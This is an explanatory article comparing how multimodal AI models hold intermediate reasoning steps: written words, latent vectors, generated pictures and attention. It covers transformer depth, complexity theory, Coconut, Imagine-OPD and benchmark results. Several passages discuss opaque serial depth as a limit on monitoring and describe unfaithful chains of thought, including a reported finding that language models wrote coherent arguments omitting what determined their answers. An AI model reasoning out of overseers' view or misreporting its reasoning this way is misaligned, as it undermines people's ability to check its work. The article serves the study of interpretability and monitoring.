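# Reasoning in words, hidden vectors, pictures and attention: how multimodal AI models represent their intermediate steps

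## What a reasoning medium is and why models need intermediate steps

A multimodal AI model takes in more than one kind of data, most often text and images, and answers questions about them. For example, it might find a missing angle from a photo of a geometry exercise. Easy questions need no intermediate steps. Harder ones have parts that depend on each other, so the model has to find one angle before it can find the next, and keep the first somewhere in the meantime. A *reasoning medium* is the form in which a model holds such intermediate results. Most current models write them out in words. Others pass along lists of numbers that people can't read directly, produce pictures, or shift which parts of the original image they draw on.

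Researchers disagree about which medium works best. Much of the disagreement stems from how computation works in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all of these models.

### Words and pixels as vectors

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), an openly released model from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of 3,584 numbers. These vectors then pass through 28 *layers*. Each layer takes in one vector per position in the text and outputs an updated vector for that position. The vector at one position after one layer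 is a *hidden state*.

A layer does two things. *Attention* moves information between positions, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. For attention, the layer computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, the formula is

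$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function replaces each score $s_j$ with $e^{s_j}/\sum_i e^{s_i}$, which makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. If one position scores two others at 2 and 0, it takes about 88% of its new information from the higher-scoring one and 12% from the other. An *attention map* shows these weights for a whole input, so that one can see how strongly a position draws on each word. Each layer runs several attention operations side by side, and in a model that generates text a position can draw only on itself and on what came before it.

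After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs all the layers again.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input, so it must turn pixels into the same kind of vectors it uses for words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard method in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches $P$ pixels wide, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. They flatten each patch into a list of colour values, multiply the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and add a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. A transformer then processes the sequence of patches as it would a sequence of words.

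Qwen2.5-VL follows this recipe with patches 14 pixels wide. Its *vision encoder*, which processes the image, has 32 layers. A small network then merges each group of four neighbouring patch vectors into one vector of 3,584 numbers. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 visual tokens, according to *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well VLMs read long texts presented as images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors as entering the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. But the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* explains that the developers changed how the language model encodes position, so that each visual token carries its vertical and horizontal place in the image. Some newer models have no encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind in which a single matrix multiplication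 turns raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into inputs for the language model.

An ordinary VLM takes in a picture as a thousand long vectors but outputs only words, one at a time. It therefore can't produce a picture and examine it, unlike a *unified model*, which both understands and generates images.

### Why one pass runs out

Within a layer, the model processes all positions at the same time. Vaswani and colleagues chose this design because the recurrent networks then in use had to process text word by word. A transformer layer connects all the words in a constant number of sequential operations, which made training much faster. But the design also limits how many successive reasoning steps the network can complete in one pass. Layers 21 and above can use a result computed in layer 20, but layer 5 cannot, because it has already finished.

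Whether this hurts depends on the problem. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but they can be done in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. A wide, shallow network can do this because the additions within each round can run in parallel. Other problems do not seem to break up this way. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of situations in which each action changes the circumstances of the next. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, no shallow circuit of reasonable size solves that problem.

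Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turn the idea into a number. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can run without passing through something a person could interpret, such as a written word. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adopt the measure with a more specific rule for what counts as interpretable, and give an estimate for a standard transformer:

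$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of a hidden state and $S$ the number of positions in the input. For the language-model part of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this comes to $28 \times (48+15+17) = 2{,}240$ with an input of 32,768 positions, and 2,100 with an input of 1,024. So making the input 32 times as long increases the depth by less than 7%, and asking a harder question of the same length doesn't increase it.

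The figure is an upper limit set by the architecture, and a trained model may use far less of it. A single pass is enough for many everyday questions, but no amount of training lets a model solve a problem in one pass if its chain of dependent steps is long enough.

A model can get around this limit by feeding a result from the top of the stack back in at the bottom. A standard transformer feeds back only the written token. Once the model has written "57", the next pass starts with 57 in its input and can use all 28 layers for what comes next. Writing a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes, and each can build on the last.

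Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets completely. In each interval the person can read the board, think, and add one word. Long problems are still solvable, provided the right things go on the board. In symbols, if $S_k$ is the text after $k$ rounds and $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, then

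$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "add to the end". Real systems do store keys and values from earlier positions to save time, which looks like a memory outside the board. As Levy and colleagues point out, that store holds nothing the model could not recompute from the text.

This argument also applies when a model feeds back something other than words. If it feeds back raw vectors, Sheffield and colleagues multiply its opaque depth by the number of vector steps, because no readable text interrupts the chain. A dozen vector steps would raise the Qwen example's opaque depth from 2,240 to 26,880. They found no depth above 17,000 among openly released models that reason in text, including some much larger than the Qwen model. A model that writes words can run an equally long computation in total, but it produces a readable word at every pass.

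### Four things to feed back

What goes back in is the cleanest way to tell the mediums apart.

With a *text chain of thought* (text CoT), the model writes its intermediate steps in ordinary words and then answers. This is by far the most common method, and Gemma 4's optional "thinking mode" is a typical example.

With *latent tokens*, the intermediate step is a vector. The model takes the hidden state from its last layer and uses it directly as the next input, without first choosing a word. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes how four recent VLMs do this. The model generates text until it produces a special start marker. It then runs on its own hidden states for a fixed number of steps, typically 6 to 12, after which the system inserts an end marker and text generation resumes. Developers train these vectors to be close to the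 encoder's vectors for a helpful picture, such as a crop of the relevant region. Latent tokens trained to stand for visual content in this way are called *latent visual tokens*.

A model can also loop vectors within a single pass, running them through the same block of layers several times for each token. This design is called *recurrent depth*, and a model that uses it is also called a looped transformer. If press reports are right, it has reached commercial systems. The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had built its Astra model this way, according to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, and said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

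A *visual chain of thought* (visual CoT) feeds an image back into the model as an intermediate step. The model may call a tool that crops, enlarges or draws on the original picture, or an image generator may produce a new one. The model's image front end processes the result like any other picture and adds its visual tokens to the context. Video generators can use a variant called a *chain of frames*, in which the successive frames of a generated clip are the steps of the solution.

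In the remaining medium, attention, the model changes the weights on existing input without adding new content. A model counting chairs in a photograph might draw mainly on the left half at one step and on the right half at the next. This medium is the hardest to define because every transformer shifts its attention in every layer. It makes sense to treat attention as a separate medium when the choice of region is itself the intermediate result and the system acts on that choice, for instance by copying the selected patch vectors back into the sequence. Cropping is a borderline case, but it belongs with visual CoT because it produces a new image for the model to process.

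Real systems mix these media. Shao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Modal-Mixed Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Latent Embeddings*, trained a VLM to write text, switch to a short run of latent visual "sketches", and switch back. *Visual Enhanced Depth Scaling for Multimodal Latent Reasoning* (2026) mentions a method that picks out image patches and injects them into latent tokens, which combines selection with vectors. The latent tokens in *Mull-Tokens* (2025) have no assigned content. Training rewards them for improving the answer, and they can hold information from text, images or both. Even a model that reasons purely in text does most of its computing in hidden states, and its attention moves over the image with each word it writes. A medium's name therefore identifies what carries results from one pass to the next, but gives little information about where the computing happens.

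### Three yardsticks

Three properties matter when comparing the mediums, and a medium can do well on one and badly on another.

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can tell from the intermediate results what the model is computing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge it. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning when given only the intermediate results. The other is to look at how training shaped those results. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, which is a reason to expect their words to keep roughly their usual meanings. That reason doesn't apply to hidden vectors, and it becomes weaker for words when later training rewards useful reasoning whether or not it reads naturally.

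This yardstick combines two questions, and conflating them causes much confusion. A step is *legible* if a person can read it, and *faithful* to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Levy and colleagues separate the two with a toy program for the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program writes one number at a time and needs all the earlier ones to compute the next. For example, it computes 42 as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The written record is legible and the program depends on it, but it omits the products and sums. If the program instead adds 10 to every number before writing it down and subtracts 10 after reading it back, the record becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. A person can still read every entry but will misunderstand all of them, while the program still arrives at 42.

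The same gap can occur in any medium. A model could generate a clear picture and then not use it when answering, or write a coherent argument that omits what determined its answer. Levy and colleagues interpret several experiments as showing that language models have done the latter. Conversely, an answer may depend entirely on a vector that nobody can read.

*Decomposability* is the degree to which one can divide reasoning into steps and check and replace each step separately. The numbered lines of a written solution look decomposable, but a hidden state that blends several half-finished results is not obviously so. One way to test decomposability is to replace a model's intermediate step with a correct one, called an *oracle step*, and see whether the answer improves. Viveiros and colleagues do this with latent visual tokens, replacing them with vectors computed from the correct intermediate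 picture.

The last measure is *information per step*, the amount that a single fed-back item can carry. In the Qwen model, a word is one choice out of 151,646, a latent token is 3,584 numbers, and a picture of 896 by 896 pixels is 1,024 vectors of that same length. A new selection only picks among content that is already there. These are upper limits, and experiments are needed to find out how much a model stores in a vector or a picture and how much of that it can use at the next step.

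### A puzzle for comparison

Viveiros and colleagues tested latent visual tokens on rotations of Tetris-like shapes. Words, vectors, pictures and attention could each plausibly be the right medium for this kind of task. We can compare the four on a smaller puzzle of the same kind. A VLM receives an image of a 3 by 3 grid, with rows numbered from the top and columns from the left. An L-shape fills the (row, column) cells (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2). Which cells does it fill after the whole grid turns 90 degrees clockwise?

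A clockwise quarter turn of this grid sends the cell $(r,c)$ to $(c,\,4-r)$. The answer, in the same order, is (1,3), (1,2), (1,1) and (2,1):

```
before      after

■ □ □       ■ ■ ■
■ □ □       ■ □ □
■ ■ □       □ □ □
```

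## The case for reasoning in words

A model can solve the grid puzzle entirely in words by writing down the four filled cells, applying the rotation rule to each, and writing down the results. Advocates of text CoT think most reasoning about images can work this way, because once the image is in the model's context, words can hold whatever intermediate results the model needs. Wei, Wang and colleagues gave an early, broad version of this view in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They suggested that a written chain of thought could help, at least in principle, with any task that people can solve through language.

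### From prompts to reinforcement learning

Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a written solution and an answer, and then added a new question. They didn't train the model. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model replied 27. After worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It helped only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (learned numbers) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical solutions and did worse than with ordinary prompts.

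Writing out steps improved accuracy only when the steps had meaningful content and came before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens helped just by giving the model more passes through its layers. They had models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem called for, and accuracy stayed about where it was without any steps. It also stayed there when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer.

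Prompting gets a model to imitate worked solutions. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own solutions and training favours the ones that earn a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through this training to produce a long internal chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

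Leading multimodal models reason in words by default in late 2026. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as inputs, text as the only output, and reasoning effort settings from low to max. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster model aimed at visual reasoning, uses medium effort by default. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also takes text and images as input and produces text, with five reasoning levels. Users often can't see the reasoning itself. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, never returns its raw chain of thought, according to Roboflow's vendor page *Claude Fable 5*.

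Astra is not a pure example of reasoning in words. OpenAI reportedly built recurrent depth into part of the model, and Fortune (2026) noted that this would leave some of its reasoning out of the text.

### What writing adds, in theory

Opaque serial depth measures what one model can do in a single pass. Complexity theory provides a more general result about which problems a model with a fixed number of layers can still solve as inputs get longer.

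If such a transformer has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates with any number of inputs. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought tend to place them inside this class. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ excludes some ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

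Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when the model may write $t(n)$ tokens before answering a question of $n$ tokens. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with that many. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

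where $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, solves in about $t$ steps, and $\mathsf{SPACE}(s)$ those it solves with about $s$ cells of memory. A second upper bound is that a Turing machine can do the transformer's work in about $t(n)^2+n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The left side of the formula means that each written token buys at least one step of general-purpose computation. The benefit depends heavily on how many tokens the model writes:

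| Tokens written | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about $\log n$ | only problems that need about $\log n$ cells of memory |
| about $n$ | everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and possibly more |
| polynomial in $n$ | exactly P, the problems a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

A transformer can solve the street-map problem once it can generate about $n^2$ tokens. With no limit on the number of tokens, it can simulate any Turing machine, according to the survey.

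These results concern idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers grow with the logarithm of the total length. For the left side of the formula, they also make three assumptions: attention splits its weight equally among the positions it selects and gives none to the rest, a position can't attend to itself, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of the hidden state. The upper bounds don't need these three assumptions.

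*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers with constant precision, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, these transformers are weaker still. They can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class of circuits without majority gates, so they can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With $T(n)$ written tokens, where $T$ is any polynomial, and vectors whose length grows only as $\log n$, they can solve any problem that a circuit of $T(n)$ gates can solve.

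In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate per token. The position encoding at each step specifies the type of the next gate and where to find its two inputs. Attention fetches those two values, the small network in the layer computes the result, and the model writes it down for later passes to use. A row of dots can't do this because the dots don't record any gate's output, and Li and colleagues give this as the reason dots failed in the 2022 experiment. The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the position encodings, so each input length may need a different transformer, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every length.

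Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind, including one that required tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements, like following five cups as someone shuffles them. A person would write down the current order after every shuffle. Combining the shuffles in pairs takes fewer rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of shuffles, so a model with a fixed number of layers eventually doesn't have enough. Models that wrote down the order after each shuffle solved the task, while accuracy without written steps mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing among five options.

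A control condition supports the theory's explanation. Li and colleagues trained some models to predict the same partial results without feeding the predictions back in. These models had the same information in their training data but still failed the cup task. The successful models' test was easier in one respect, because the experimenters supplied the correct steps so far and measured whether the model predicted every next step.

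The theorems make it hard to argue that words are too weak a medium for complicated computation. However, they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a polynomial number of passes through a large model may take far too much computation to be practical. The proofs would hold even if the written symbols were zeros and ones instead of English, so a preference for words needs a different justification.

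### Why words are easier to learn from

Much human reasoning is already written down, in proofs, worked exercises, arguments and explanations of code. A language model learns to imitate this writing before anyone trains it to reason, which is why eight examples were enough for Wei and colleagues. They noted that a large set of high-quality solutions for training would be costly to assemble.

No comparable library of correct hidden vectors exists. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) discusses what this means for Coconut, a method for reasoning in hidden vectors that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Coconut starts from written solutions and replaces more of the steps with vectors at each stage of training. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it reached 34.1% on GSM8K. Without the gradual schedule it reached 14.4%, below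 the 16.5% of a model that answered with no steps, so the vectors were useful only when written reasoning had guided their training.

Zou and colleagues also offer a proof that a schedule of this kind is necessary. But the proof assumes that an unguided model's vectors come from a worse distribution than an expert's would, so it is better as an explanation of the failure than as evidence that the failure is unavoidable.

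Text also makes training faster. The developer knows the correct earlier words of a solution, so the model can train on every position at once. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) points out that latent tokens have no such known values, so training often has to compute them one after another. Some evidence suggests that models reason better in words even after training on vectors. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), models trained with a continuous chain of thought performed best when they wrote ordinary discrete tokens at test time.

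### Rounding away small errors

When a model writes a word, it discards almost everything else in the hidden state. This can help by removing small disturbances. Suppose the model scores "57" at 9.0 and "58" at 6.0, and a small disturbance lowers the first score to 8.7. The model still picks "57", and the next pass starts from the same vector for "57" as it would have without the disturbance, whereas a latent token would carry the disturbance forward.

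Zou and colleagues formalise this. They consider only disturbances too small to change the top-scoring word, and prove that these never alter a written chain. That is true almost by definition. The more informative result is the one for latent tokens. If random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ enters each of the $d$ numbers in the hidden state at every step, the expected squared error after $M$ steps is

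$$\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\; d\sigma^2$$

where $L$ is the most that one step can stretch the difference between two states. Because $L$ is a maximum, the formula is best read as a ceiling. For six steps and $L=1.1$, the ceiling is about 10 times the error from a single step, and it grows exponentially with more steps. For $L=0.9$ it is 3.8 times, and it never exceeds 5.3 however long the chain gets. So latent reasoning isn't bound to drift, and how badly it does depends on the network.

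Zou and colleagues added noise to two versions of GPT-2 while the models solved GSM8K problems. The version that reasoned in text kept its accuracy until the noise reached a threshold and then declined sharply, while the latent version got worse from the start. The test somewhat favored text, because the noise was added just before the choice of word, where rounding to a single word protects best against it. Noise in earlier layers could reach later passes through the stored keys and values.

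Text did better on arithmetic, where exactness should matter most. On GSM8K without added noise, GPT-2 scored 42.9% with text and 34.1% with Coconut. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 49.4% with text and 33.2% with Coconut, although text used about 28 tokens per problem and Coconut only 8. The paper's own system, VITAL, writes a few tokens and handles the rest in vectors. It scored 46.0% with about 11 steps, counting both words and vectors, and the tokens it wrote were heavily skewed towards numbers. Accuracy depended on which tokens were written. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, writing the most important fifth of the tokens in each step gave 64.1%, while writing the least important fifth gave 59.2%, about the same as Coconut's 60.2%.

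These are very small models by 2026 standards, and the advantage doesn't extend to every task. On ProsQA, a logic benchmark that requires searching among possible paths, GPT-2 scored 97.0% with latent tokens and 77.5% with text. Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to the same rounding, because picking one word also commits the model to one path.

### Rewarding good chains

Reinforcement learning needs to know how likely the model was to do what it did. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that Zhou and colleagues also use, shows why. The model generates $G$ solutions to the same problem, and each solution gets a reward $R_i$, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

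$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If one of four solutions is correct, it gets a score of about 1.73 and the other three get about −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct solution more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. To control the size of the change, the algorithm divides the new probability of each token by the old one. This is easy for words because the model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

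A latent token is a vector that the network computes, with no probability attached. VITAL works around this with a small extra network that decides at each step whether to write a word or feed back a vector. For a vector step, GRPO uses only the probability of that decision. It can therefore adjust how often the model feeds back a vector, but it can't directly compare that vector with others the model might have produced.

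Any finite set of symbols would provide both this advantage and the rounding. For example, *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* describes a method that groups hidden states into a learned vocabulary of discrete latent tokens, which also allows ordinary next-token training and rewards for individual steps. Words have the further advantages of a huge supply of existing examples and of being readable by people, which lets developers monitor a model's reasoning.

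### Visual operations in words

All of this would be of little use to a VLM if words couldn't express operations on pictures. For the L-shape puzzle they can:

```
filled:  (1,1) (2,1) (3,1) (3,2)
rule:    (r,c) -> (c, 4-r)

(1,1) -> (1,3)
(2,1) -> (1,2)
(3,1) -> (1,1)
(3,2) -> (2,1)
```

Each line needs only one cell and the rule, and the finished list can serve as the input for another rotation. But if the model misreads a cell at the start, the result will be wrong even if it applies the rule correctly. The text also grows with the number of cells, and a photograph has no grid to make the coordinates obvious.

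In *Thinking Without Images*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on photographs. Some visual CoT methods crop and enlarge parts of the original picture, which helps with small details but requires repeated tool calls. Cai, Liu and colleagues instead trained a model to describe the zoom without performing it. At each step, the model names a region and then writes what closer inspection would show. For example, when asked which side of a river a suitcase is on, the model wrote that it was mentally zooming into the left bank, described a person with a suitcase near a black metal railing, and answered "left". CapImagine, a related method, also has models describe imagined visual content in words.

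The training method, Imagine-OPD, uses two copies of the same model. The student gets the picture and the question and writes a solution. The teacher also gets enlarged crops of the relevant regions, which human-annotated boxes mark out, and the correct answer. It doesn't write anything. It reads the student's solution and, at each position, computes its own probabilities for the next word. For each solution, training tries to reduce

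$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{w} q_t(w)\,\log\frac{q_t(w)}{p_t(w)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution, $w$ runs over the vocabulary, and $q_t(w)$ and $p_t(w)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $w$ at position $t$. The inner sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as the student departs from the teacher. The student thus gets feedback on every word, from a version of itself that has seen the details up close. After training, it works from the original picture alone.

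Cai and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 19,000 examples. They tested the results on four benchmarks that call for fine visual detail, and compared them with four systems that they class as reasoning with image tools. The table includes the best two of those, DeepEyes and TreeVGR-7B (accuracy in %):

| Model | V* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite | Average |
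|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 80.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 50.1 | 70.4 |
| Imagine-OPD-4B | 88.0 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 56.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 50.3 | 72.6 |
| Imagine-OPD-8B | 87.4 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 58.1 | 77.1 |
| DeepEyes | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 53.2 | 72.8 |
| TreeVGR-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 73.1 | 54.9 | 74.1 |

The trained models also ran 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as the models that used tools. But much of their lead in accuracy was there from the start, since the 8-billion-parameter model already matched DeepEyes on average before this training. Comparing the same model before and after training is fairer, and shows substantial average gains of 6.3 and 4.5 points.

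The source of the gains is less clear. When the 4-billion-parameter model's teacher saw the crops but not the answer, the model scored 87.4% on V*, which captured almost the full improvement. On HR-Bench-4K, the same teacher produced only 1.5 points of the 5.0-point gain, and a teacher with the answer but no crops produced 0.2, so the student needed a teacher with both. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for correct answers did worse than the full method on all three benchmarks in that comparison. The written zoom may have caused the gains, or the training may have made the model better at perceiving small things. Cai and colleagues studied only zooming, so the result may not carry over to rotation, drawing or other operations.

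### One look or many

Words describe shapes imprecisely. "The line curves upward near the right edge" fits many different lines, and giving enough coordinates to identify one of them would take a very long text. A related objection is that a VLM encodes the picture once and then generates only text, so its reasoning can stop matching what the picture contains.

The vision encoder typically processes the image once, before the model writes anything, but the language model keeps the visual tokens in its context and can draw on different patches for each new word.

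Cai and colleagues tested whether their training made text-only models direct more attention to the relevant parts of a picture. They used TreeBench, a benchmark that marks which regions of each picture contain the evidence for the answer. They took the attention from the answer's words to the picture, subtracted the attention produced by a generic request to describe the image, and kept the positive part. The share of this question-specific attention that fell inside the marked regions rose from 23.6% to 27.4% for the smaller model and from 26.0% to 29.6% for the larger one, so over 70% still fell elsewhere. Accuracy rose by nearly 4 points in both cases, but the study doesn't establish that the shift in attention caused the better answers.

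Attention can't recover detail that the encoder has lost. In Qwen2.5-VL, each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels. If several tiny letters share one token and its vector doesn't distinguish them, the model can't read them, however much it attends to that token. An enlarged crop would spread the letters over several tokens. This may be why DeepEyes and TreeVGR-7B kept their lead on V*, where the answer often depends on a very small object.

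## The case for reasoning in hidden vectors

In a written solution to a word problem, a few numbers and operations matter for the answer, and many words only make it read as English. A transformer spends about the same amount of computation on each. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) see this as a basic fault of text CoT, since only a few words in a reasoning chain demand difficult planning. They argue that a model should reason without the constraints of language and use words only when it needs them. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which people's language areas stayed largely inactive during reasoning, though this is weak evidence about transformers, which learn most of what they know by imitating text.

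Hidden vectors can also keep information that a word discards. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 0.45 and "right" 0.40. Once it writes "left", the next pass starts from the same vector as if the model had been certain. This rounding protects text from small errors, but here it removes a good alternative from the next input. Later positions can still use the stored keys and values, but only a latent token carries the last layer's whole output forward.

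Reasoning in words loses more information when the problem involves images. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of people solving a jigsaw puzzle, who picture how two pieces might fit instead of describing each outline in words. A model could draw the pieces, but Yang and colleagues argue that training one model to both reason and generate images often makes it worse at reasoning. They hope that a few vectors can hold the relevant shape without a long description or a finished picture.

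### Feeding the last hidden state back

Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, puts a start marker right after the question and from then on uses each last hidden state as the next input. If the start marker is at position $i$, the model's inputs up to a later position $t$ in this mode are

$$E_t=[\,e(x_1),\dots,e(x_i),\,h_i,\,h_{i+1},\dots,h_{t-1}\,]$$

where $e(x)$ is the vector for token $x$ in the lookup table and $h$ is a last hidden state. After a fixed number of steps, an end marker switches the model back to words. Hao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to stop, and it worked about as well as a fixed number.

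Training replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time, beginning with the first. With two vectors per step, the cafeteria problem from the previous section would go through these stages:

```
Stage 0:  question | 23 - 20 = 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | answer 9
Stage 1:  question | v1 v2       | 3 + 6 = 9 | answer 9
Stage 2:  question | v1 v2       | v3 v4     | answer 9
```

At each stage, the training loss covers only the words that remain, so the vectors are trained to make the rest of the solution easier to predict and don't have to match the deleted step. The model may therefore find a better representation than the sentence the vectors replace. In training, a chain of $n$ vectors takes $n+1$ passes through the model.

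The strongest result for Coconut came from ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built from statements linking made-up concepts, such as "grimpus" and "rorpus". The model must find a chain of links from a named individual to the right concept, and many chains don't reach it. GPT-2 did far better with vectors than with text, and generated about 14 tokens per question instead of 49. When reasoning in text, it often invented links after reaching a dead end. On ProntoQA, an easier logic benchmark, both methods scored about 99%, but Coconut used 9 tokens and text used 92.

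Hao and colleagues think the vectors allow a kind of search. To test this, they stopped the latent chain early, had the model continue in words, and measured the probability of each concept it might name next. In one problem, four concepts were one link away from "Alex". After one vector, the model favoured "lempus", but gave it a probability of only 0.33. After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through "grimpus", another of the four. The first vector had apparently represented several branches at once. Later theoretical work describes how one vector can hold several paths in superposition.

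That may be a correct description of the vectors, but it doesn't explain the accuracy. Hao and colleagues also trained models on the same schedule without any vectors. In one version they deleted the written steps and put nothing in their place. In another they inserted "pause" tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute at but carry no result from one step to the next. They also compared iCoT, an earlier method that removes the written steps token by token. Accuracy in %:

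| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text CoT | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same schedule, steps deleted | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Same schedule, pause tokens | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| iCoT | 30.0 | 98.2 |

On ProsQA, a model with no latent tokens does almost as well as Coconut, and iCoT does slightly better. Writing out a path may well hurt by committing the model to it too early, as Zou and colleagues suggested, but the training schedule seems to fix this, rather than the vectors. Arithmetic provides better evidence for vectors. Coconut does worse there than reasoning in text, but it beats pause tokens by 10 points, and its accuracy rises as the number of vectors per step goes from zero to one to two. When Hao and colleagues decoded the first vector in one problem into words, they found intermediate values of the calculation.

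Later methods give the vectors more guidance. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) contrasts Coconut with CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025. In CODI, a teacher solves the problem in words and a student solves it in vectors. The student must produce the right answer and match the teacher's hidden states at certain steps, so its latent chain takes on some of the written solution's structure. Other methods, like VITAL, bring back some of the words. All of these methods still need a supply of good written solutions.

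### Looping inside a single pass

Recurrent depth needs no written solutions at all. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter language model of this kind on ordinary text, code and mathematics. It has only eight layers, in three groups. The first two layers, the *prelude* $P$, turn the input text $x$ into vectors $e$. The middle four, the *recurrent block* $R$, run $r$ times. The last two, the *coda* $C$, turn the result into probabilities $p$ for the next word:

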